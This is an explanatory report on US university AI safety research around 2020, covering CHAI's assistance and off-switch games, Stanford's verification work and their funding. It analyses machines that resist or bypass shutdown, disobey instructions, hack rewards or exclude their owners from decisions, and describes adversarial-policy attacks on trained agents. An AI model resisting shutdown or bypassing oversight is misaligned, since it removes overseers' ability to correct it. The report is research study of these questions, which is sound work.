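# Academic AI safety research groups in US universities around 2020

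## What counted as AI safety research at a US university around 2020?

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal. In the 2000s, interest in the subject came mostly from small non-profits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and from people who discussed it online. Between 2015 and 2020, a small number of professors at US universities set up centers, research groups, seminars and courses on it. Some worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others wanted cars, aircraft and robots that run on learned software to behave predictably. Both kinds of professor used the term "AI safety", and around 2020 researchers still disagreed about what the field included.

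### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Some researchers used "AI safety" to mean keeping future, very capable systems under human control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines it as a field that "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers with this aim often worked on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting a system to pursue what people want.

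For others, the term meant making existing systems reliable enough to use where mistakes could do serious harm. Some definitions were broad enough to include both aims. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) defines the term to cover any technical problem that makes an AI system diverge harmfully from its designer's intentions, and doesn't specify how capable the system must be. Its example is a robot vacuum that is rewarded for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

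The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley aimed to keep future AI systems under human control. According to its mission statement, AI research will probably produce machines more capable than humans across a wide range of objectives. People cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some could do irreversible harm, so the center set out to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. When CHAI opened, TerraSwarm (2016), the blog of another research center, quoted CHAI's leader, Stuart Russell, as saying that "AI systems must remain under human control".

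The Stanford Center for AI Safety shows that a group could work on reliability without raising superhuman machines or extinction. Its undated brochure for companies, *Affiliates Program*, mentions neither and describes the problem as one of trust: manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare increasingly depend on AI, yet people find it very hard to reason about software that a machine has learned from data. The topics it lists include formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every allowed input), resistance to deliberately altered inputs, safe exploration and fairness. One of the center's professors, Mykel Kochenderfer, works on air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and self-driving cars, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI.

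Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, noticed the same absence ("Zero mention of AGI or alignment") and took the Stanford center as proof that near-term and long-term safety work overlap. The topics do overlap, but people who agreed on that disagreed sharply about whether results for an aircraft or a car would still hold for a much more capable system.

The two meanings have since moved closer together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single framework for highly autonomous systems and safety-critical uses. Its 17 authors include Russell and Clark Barrett, one of the Stanford center's professors. The vision statement on the Stanford Center for AI Safety website now includes "alignment with human values". The field has also spread well beyond Berkeley and Stanford. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists people from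 at least 20 US universities, including Penn, Wisconsin, Delaware and New Hampshire.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Both of the definitions quoted above, the long-term one and the looser one, refer back to a single paper from June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The authors illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

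- Avoiding negative side effects: a robot that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, since the vase has no bearing on its reward.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes may disable its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw out a stray candy wrapper but should put aside a stray cellphone.
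- Safe exploration: a robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot should behave sensibly in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong goal. Oversight is a problem when the designer has the right goal but cannot evaluate it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is correct, because the system learns from too little or the wrong data.

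*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, three of whom (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané) worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credits the Google Brain researchers with leading the work, so the paper that university groups would cite for years came mainly from an industry lab. The affiliations were also looser than the title page suggests. Christiano was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, and did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the end of August 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute (2016), which interviewed him. In 2021 Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano started the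 Alignment Research Center.

The paper gave both sorts of researcher something to work on. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and they proposed experiments that a student could run on ordinary machine learning systems. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, judged the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. The paper also described two older communities that had thought about safety separately, neither of which had done much with modern machine learning. Engineers of "cyber-physical" systems had formally verified the whole federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but such proofs are often infeasible for modern machine learning. A "futurist" community, including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had studied superintelligent AI more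 philosophically. The two meanings of AI safety follow this older division fairly closely.

The list of five problems did not cover the whole field. Amodei and colleagues put security, misuse, fairness, privacy and transparency under "related problems", so the five leave out attacks on neural networks with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong), a large topic in universities by 2020. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which a system operates, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with a real case each and examines what the 2016 framework misses.

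### How a US research group works

The principal investigator of a US research group, usually a professor, chooses its general direction, raises its money and answers to the university and the funders for how the group spends it. PhD students, who stay for five or six years, do much of the daily research. Postdocs, who already have a doctorate and stay for a few years, run their own projects and help supervise the students. A center is often just several such groups that share a name, some money and a few staff.

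Students are a large part of the budget. A professor who supports one from research money pays a stipend, benefits and usually tuition, and the university adds overhead, a percentage charge for buildings and administration. At Washington University in St. Louis, the overhead rate on federally funded campus research was 57.5 percent from July 2020 to June 2021, according to its *Federal Facilities & Administrative Rates Policies & Procedures*. Universities commonly exempt tuition from the charge, as UC Riverside's *Proposal Preparation & Submission* explains. Suppose, using round numbers rather than any university's actual prices, that a student's stipend and benefits come to $40,000 a year and tuition to $20,000. Overhead at 57.5 percent on the $40,000 adds $23,000, for a total of $83,000 a year. At that cost, $1 million a year would support 12 students, with almost nothing left for postdocs,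 computers or staff.

How much a sum of money can pay for depends partly on whether the university classes it as a gift or a grant. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, revised 2022) defines a gift as money from a donor who expects nothing significant in return except recognition and use of the money as the donor wished. A grant is one kind of "sponsored project", in which the university signs an agreement to do specified work. The table lists the usual differences. Its entry on unspent gifts comes from the University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO*.

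| | Gift | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | The donor may name a purpose, but the professor does not commit to a specific line of inquiry | The professor commits to a written plan and a line-by-line budget |
| Reporting | Progress reports and a summary of spending | Regular financial reports and audits, often with technical reports |
| Unspent money | The university keeps it | The university usually returns it |
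| Overhead | Often a separate gift fee | The full negotiated rate, unless the funder limits it or the university waives it |

UC Berkeley deducts a fee from every gift, including research gifts, under its *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006). Federal money always counts as a sponsored award. Private foundations, however, call almost all of their payments "grants", including many that a university would class as gifts, according to the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022). So when a foundation announced a "grant" to a professor working on AI safety, one could not tell from the word alone how much overhead the university would take or how closely the professor had to follow a plan. Freedom to change the plan probably mattered a good deal in a young field, where a research question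 could look unpromising a year after someone had written it into a proposal.

Funders can also support a named student directly through a fellowship, and Stanford charges no overhead on such awards. The student then depends less on the professor's funding and can more easily choose a topic the professor has no money for.

### Main events, 2015 to 2020

Entries that give only a year rely on *Timeline of AI safety*, an unofficial chronology.

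- January 2015: AI researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico, and the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then committed $10 million.
- Mid-2015: The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, as the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* records. The money, from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, went both to proofs of software correctness and to MIRI's work on superintelligent systems.
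- 2015: OpenAI started with the support of Musk and Sam Altman.
- June 21, 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Google's announcement, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, followed a day later.
- August 29, 2016: UC Berkeley announced CHAI. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work around 2020 and since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported the launch with $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*.
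- Early 2017: A conference at Asilomar, California, produced the Asilomar AI Principles. In the same year Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.
- 2018: The Stanford Center for AI Safety opened, and Open Philanthropy began an annual AI fellowship.
- 2019: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first held back the full version, which set off an argument about when researchers should publish.
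- 2020: OpenAI unveiled GPT-3. Around the end of the year Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and they started Anthropic in 2021.

### Which groups count

There is no official list of AI safety groups at US universities. The unofficial ones list people instead of groups, cover the whole world and differ widely. In the figures Leech collected in 2020, 94 people had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. The AI Watch database had 778 entries, many for people who were inactive or worked on other risks.

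This report classifies groups by purpose as well as topic, because the same work can be done for reasons other than safety. Leech gives the example of robustness. If noise reliably breaks a system, fixing it makes the system both safer and more useful, so a company might pay for the fix without thinking about safety. A group counts if a professor at a US university led it, it was active at some point between 2015 and the end of 2020, and it either named risks from advanced AI as a reason for its work or worked on verification, robustness or safe robots in order to prevent harm. Seminars and courses with the same aims also count.

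The rule leaves out groups that applied AI to social problems without studying the safety of the AI itself. The University of Southern California opened one such group, the Center on Artificial Intelligence for Social Solutions, in the same week that CHAI opened. *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016) covers the two together. The rule also misses any professor who solved a safety problem but described the work as something else, and nobody knows how many did.

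## Who led Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and what did it work on?

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, led CHAI from its launch in August 2016. He and Peter Norvig had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the launch, knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic with a stronger focus on reducing risks from advanced AI. Much of the center's early research developed the idea that a machine should treat what people want as something it still has to learn.

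### People and size

Seven other professors joined Russell at the start. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Andrew Critch, on leave from MIRI, helped set up the center and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an unofficial chronology.

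*Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) described the center's first four years. By September 2020 the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate students and postdocs (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of five. It had formal branches at Michigan and Cornell. Griffiths was at Princeton by then. He and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, also at Princeton, were CHAI investigators, but Russell did not list Princeton as a branch.

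These numbers probably overstate how many people worked on the center's main idea. The Cornell and Michigan members had their own research programs, and the center's bibliography includes, for example, a paper by Halpern and colleagues on how computers in a network choose a leader. Russell left both branches' work out of his list of the center's main results. The work below came mostly from Berkeley, where Russell, Dragan and Abbeel wrote many of the papers with their students.

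### The "standard model" and Russell's alternative

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a designer writes down an objective and the machine looks for the behavior that scores highest on it. The designer almost always leaves something out, such as a vase in a cleaning robot's path, and a more capable machine can find more ways to raise its score by sacrificing whatever was left out.

Russell's everyday example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. A company sets it to maximize "engagement", and it does so whether or not the result is good for users. Russell blames such systems for pushing people towards political extremes, though the progress report cites no study for that effect. The example doesn't depend on that effect, because users plainly care about more than clicks and time on a site.

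The center proposed to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to help people get the future they prefer.
2. It starts out uncertain about what they prefer.
3. It learns about their preferences from what they do.

People reveal their preferences when they make choices, correct a robot, give an order or press an off switch. A 2019 paper by the Berkeley student Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that a robot can also learn something about people's preferences from the state of a room, because people have already arranged the room to suit themselves.

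### How an assistance game works

An assistance game is a mathematical version of the three principles. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) presented the center's first one in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method in which a machine watches someone act, assumes the person is acting well, and works out which reward would explain the behavior.

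The older method has two flaws as a way to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, but if it copies the person's reward, it will try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will slow down, point out where the spare coffee is and let the robot try.

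The assistance game deals with both by making the human a player:

- A human and a robot act in the same world. Both can see its current state and each other's actions.
- A number or list of numbers, written θ (theta), describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
- At each step both players choose an action. The two actions and the current state determine how likely each next state is.
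- Both players then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Payoffs further in the future may count for less.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total payoff. Because the robot and the human share the same payoff, both do better when the human reveals θ and the robot learns it, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

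Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the "expert" demonstration, the human ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is above one half. Its average guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are actually worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but a robot that expects her to teach will conclude that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51.

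However, both players have to understand what the demonstration means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of strategies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. A robot that reads a careless choice as a deliberate lesson could do worse than one that treats it as an ordinary choice.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game can be turned into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, but this problem can still be very large. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also works when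 the human is not perfectly rational. It let them solve larger games, in which the human taught the robot and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task while it is off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

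In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The human knows the action's actual value.

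- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

So the robot waits. It shares the human's goals and she knows better than it does, so her having an off switch is worth 4 to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

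The robot must also treat the human's decision as information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield something between 0 and 2, and the robot would do better to act. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a robot that can't learn more about its objective can replace the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as if it had no doubts.

People make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4.

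The 0.4 is also the probability that the robot gives to the action being bad, and the match is not a coincidence. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only while the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A more confident robot is therefore less tolerant of human error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
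|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is then

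Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is large when her decisions track her interests. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very unsure (σ² is high) and the human is sensible, but not when the robot's best guess is strongly for or against the action and it expects her to overrule it often.

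*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticizes the bell curve and this model of human error as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that five statistics determine that choice. The analysis supports the basic tradeoff between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes, but the original formula now looks like a special case.

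Nobody at the center thought that a machine should always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea of what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. In the simulations, this problem got worse as the robot had more actions to choose from. Russell concluded from a related paper, "Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017), that if the best-performing machine sometimes disobeys, companies competing on performance will tend to build machines that sometimes ignore instructions.

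### What if the machine is sure and wrong?

The argument for a safe off switch fails in the case shown in the last row of the table, as the center acknowledged. Russell called the off-switch game only a partial solution. If a machine starts with the wrong assumptions and mistakenly comes to believe that it knows human preferences perfectly, it can still resist shutdown.

The robot may bypass the human even if it isn't completely certain. Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but a design error makes the robot estimate the chance at 0.99. The human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.5. The robot has bypassed a fairly reliable human and made her worse off, and it can't detect the mistake from its calculation.

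Carey made this criticism in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018); CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. He constructed cases in which a programmer's error about the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that it would be better for shutdown to depend on one small component that people can check than on the machine's entire model of human preferences being right.

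A related objection appears on an undated page on the website Arbital under the name "problem of fully updated deference". Deferring is useful to a machine because it provides information. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it has no more reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this themselves. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, a robot that could discover the action's true value some other way would get the full 6 without asking anyone, which is more than 6 − 10*e* if the human makes any mistakes.

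How much this matters depends on whether the machine's model is roughly right. If it is, a machine that stops deferring has learned enough to act well, and little is lost. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something badly wrong. The off-switch game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into machines, but it offers no guarantee if the designers get that uncertainty wrong.

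### Inverse reward design

A robot can become too certain of its goal by taking the objective its designer wrote down literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward leaves it out. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into lava if that is the shortest way. An inverse-reward-design robot works out which true preferences could have led Alice to write this reward for the terrain she had in mind. Because her training map had no lava, the robot would have behaved the same way there whether she hated lava,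 liked it or didn't care, so it can't infer her view of lava from the written reward.

The inference assumes that Alice is a fairly good designer but not a perfect one. For each possible true reward, the robot calculates how well her written reward would have worked in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the training behavior)

The number β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The exact calculation takes too much computation, because it requires comparing every reward Alice could have written and planning a route for each, so the researchers used approximations.

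The robot still has to act despite its uncertainty. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for crossing a patch of lava. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by averages will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case, which is −10, so it goes around.

They tested this in "Lavaland", a small grid world. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the easier version, the robot had a sensor reading that identified lava. In the harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and had not been told that lava existed. Robots that used inverse reward design ran into lava less often than those that took the reward literally. They also avoided a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one of two sensors. The method did noticeably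 worse when the designer first sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target with a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot began reasoning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things, which this version could not do. They also note that the method works only if the possibilities the robot considers include the true reward or something close to it, so wrong initial assumptions are a problem here too. Alice was simulated, so no real designer wrote a reward for the experiment.

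### Games with real people

The center then tried to replace the ideal human player with a more realistic one. Russell said the first attempts confirmed that people are more complicated than simple models allow, but also showed that some progress was possible.

One of these attempts used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks must work around each other in a cramped kitchen. Micah Carroll, Shah and colleagues reported it in "On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (2019). AI cooks trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, did very well with those copies but much worse with a model that imitated human play. Cooks trained with a human model did better with human-like partners. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

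The result is a problem for a purely mathematical approach to assistance. In a cooperative game, two copies of a program can score highly by settling on a routine that no human would guess. The solution to an assistance game is also a matched pair of strategies, one for the robot and one for the human, so a robot that follows its strategy may be unhelpful to a person who doesn't follow theirs. The robot has to learn how people behave, and the center's researchers also published two papers on what goes wrong when it learns a mistaken model of them.

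### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), another CHAI paper on self-play, examined whether an opponent could defeat a well-trained system just by moving in the right way. Earlier adversarial examples for game-playing AI altered the pixels in the system's view, which a real-world attacker usually cannot do. A pedestrian can stand in a strange place, for example, but can't edit the image in a self-driving car's camera.

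Gleave and colleagues used simulated two-player games between robots. In one, "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The victims of the attack were existing players that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long. The attacker could play against the victim without limit but had no access to its internal workings.

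The new blocker won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for a normal one. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over untouched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value.

| Share of games the blocker won | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blindfolded |
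|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | at most 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal one but won 99 percent of games against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, and was otherwise very bad at blocking. Unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games.

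The attack did not always work. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It did very well against one victim but won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents won. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that it works better when the adversary's body has more joints for the victim to observe, though they compared only two body types.

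Retraining defended the runner against a particular adversary but not against the method used to train it. After the runner practiced against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87 percent to around 10 percent. A runner that had practiced only against the adversary lost the ability to play a normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and this adversary won at least as often as the first had. It lay down and tripped the runner instead of confusing it. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that more rounds of training might remove the confusing attacks.

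The robots were simulated, and the attacker had unlimited practice against a victim that could not adapt. The victim's inability to adapt is realistic, because companies often freeze a system after testing it. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a machine will pursue the wrong goal. It provides much better evidence that a player can beat every ordinary opponent in testing and still have a weakness that a search using little compute will find. Russell presented the paper as a demonstration of a view common at CHAI, that systems which seem reliable may have serious hidden failures.

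### ARCHES and risks from many systems

Critch took the center's work in a different direction. He and David Krueger, of the Université de Montréal, wrote the 2020 paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examined how 29 areas of AI research might affect the chance of human extinction. They knew of no earlier technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

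Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided basing their argument on superintelligence. Their main term is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop, even if everyone agreed to try. A system could fit this description without being smarter than people at everything. It might do science and engineering better than all human experts together, copy itself too quickly for anyone to contain, or be good enough at manipulation to persuade nations to give up their resources. They compare the self-copying system to a virus, which can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it.

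Prepotent AI could threaten human survival because people, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food. A large change to the planet that nobody can stop could easily take it outside that range. Critch and Krueger conclude that an arbitrary prepotent system would probably be fatal, just as an arbitrary planet would be. Engineers do not pick systems at random, which weakens the comparison. Critch and Krueger recognize this and leave open how much care would be enough. They also say they are not trying to show that extinction from AI is likely. Russell went further in the progress report and called the threat from prepotent AI "substantial (arguably inevitable)".

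The 29 research areas fall into four groups, depending on whether one or many people instruct one or many AI systems. Twelve concern one person and one system, as in the off-switch game. Within each group, Critch and Krueger distinguish between understanding a system, instructing it and controlling it when it malfunctions. They also discuss each area's possible harmful side effects, because they thought computer scientists too rarely wrote about the harm their research could do.

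ARCHES implies a criticism of the rest of the center's work. If someone solves the problem of getting one machine to serve one person, others will copy the solution, and many machines will soon serve people who disagree with each other. Those machines could interact in ways that cause a catastrophe, even if each one obeys its owner. Critch and Krueger therefore doubted that solutions for a single user would be enough.

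Some of the center's mathematical work addressed larger groups. Critch, Nishant Desai and Russell studied how a machine should act for several people with different beliefs and preferences. In a 2019 paper he had begun at MIRI, Critch proved that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate with limited computing power, without getting stuck reasoning about what each expects the other to expect. By 2020 Russell had made interactions between independent AI systems a significant part of the center's plans.

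ARCHES also addresses the dispute over whether safety work on existing AI systems helps with future ones. Critch and Krueger thought that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk but that solving its safety problems could still be useful. They worried that a method might work on a self-driving car, give people false confidence, and then fail on a much more capable system. They saw working out which methods would carry over as a research problem in its own right.

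### *Human Compatible* and the center's influence

Russell presented the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. The book explains the standard model, why he thinks it could lead to disaster, and how machines that are uncertain about human preferences might avoid it. It also covers surveillance, employment and autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook included the same ideas and much of the technical work. Almost 1,500 universities used the textbook, so it may have introduced more students to assistance games than the research papers did.

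The center sent most of its papers to selective general AI conferences because Russell wanted the new model to become normal AI research, not the specialty of a small safety community. Funders valued the respectability this brought. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors written around 2020 or 2021, praised the center for giving a controversial subject academic legitimacy. Founders Pledge overstated the technical results, however, when it credited the center with proving that assistance games lead to machines that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The off-switch theorem holds only if the human is rational enough and the robot is uncertain in the right way, as the center had acknowledged.

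By 2020 the center had influenced how researchers described the problem more than how engineers built AI. Russell wrote that the field was unlikely to give up the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. He said the center was only in the first phase of making the new model practical. Search, planning and reinforcement learning would all need new versions that worked with uncertain objectives. He hoped to show the benefits in products such as recommender systems and digital assistants.

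Researchers have continued to find gaps in the original theory. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which cites both Carey and the Arbital page, studies a human and a machine that have different information. The original game assumes that the human knows whether the machine's proposed action is good. Without that assumption, even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch.

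For example, suppose a machine installs software updates, half of them minor and half major, for an owner who is busy on half of all days. A minor update is worth +10 to her on a quiet day and +5 on a busy one, while a major update is worth +10 on a quiet day and −20 on a busy one. Only the machine can tell which kind an update is, and only she knows whether she is busy. If the machine always asks, she will agree on quiet days and refuse on busy ones, because the average update is worth −7.5 on a busy day. The average result is then 5. If the machine installs minor updates without asking and asks only about major ones, the average rises to 6.25. The machine serves her better by sometimes leaving her out of the decision, even though she makes no mistakes. That is harmless with software updates, but a machine that knows far more than its owner would have many more occasions to make the same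 calculation.

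## What did the Stanford Center for AI Safety do?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety developed ways to check that learned software does what its designers require, mainly in aircraft, cars and robots. While CHAI's researchers asked what goal a machine should have, most of the Stanford group started from a requirement that an engineer could already write down, such as "never report a clear path when another aircraft is close ahead". They then tried to find out whether a neural network met it.

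### Founding, leaders and themes

The center probably opened in 2018. The oldest archived copy of its website is from October 25, 2018, and *Timeline of AI safety* found no launch announcement. Stanford University named the center as a partner when it launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in March 2019.

Four professors and their research groups made up the center:

- Clark Barrett, in computer science, worked on automated reasoning and the formal verification of software and hardware. He had come from New York University in 2016.
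- David Dill, also in computer science, worked on the theory of formal verification and its use in designing systems.
- Mykel Kochenderfer, in aeronautics and astronautics, studied how to make good decisions under uncertainty. He had worked on aircraft collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before he joined Stanford in 2013.
- Dorsa Sadigh, in computer science and electrical engineering, designed algorithms for robots and cars that have to deal with people.

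Kochenderfer was a co-director by January 2020, according to Stanford HAI's page for the *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception*, where he and Barrett spoke. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer had published together on neural networks in February 2017, so the center grew at least partly out of an existing collaboration.

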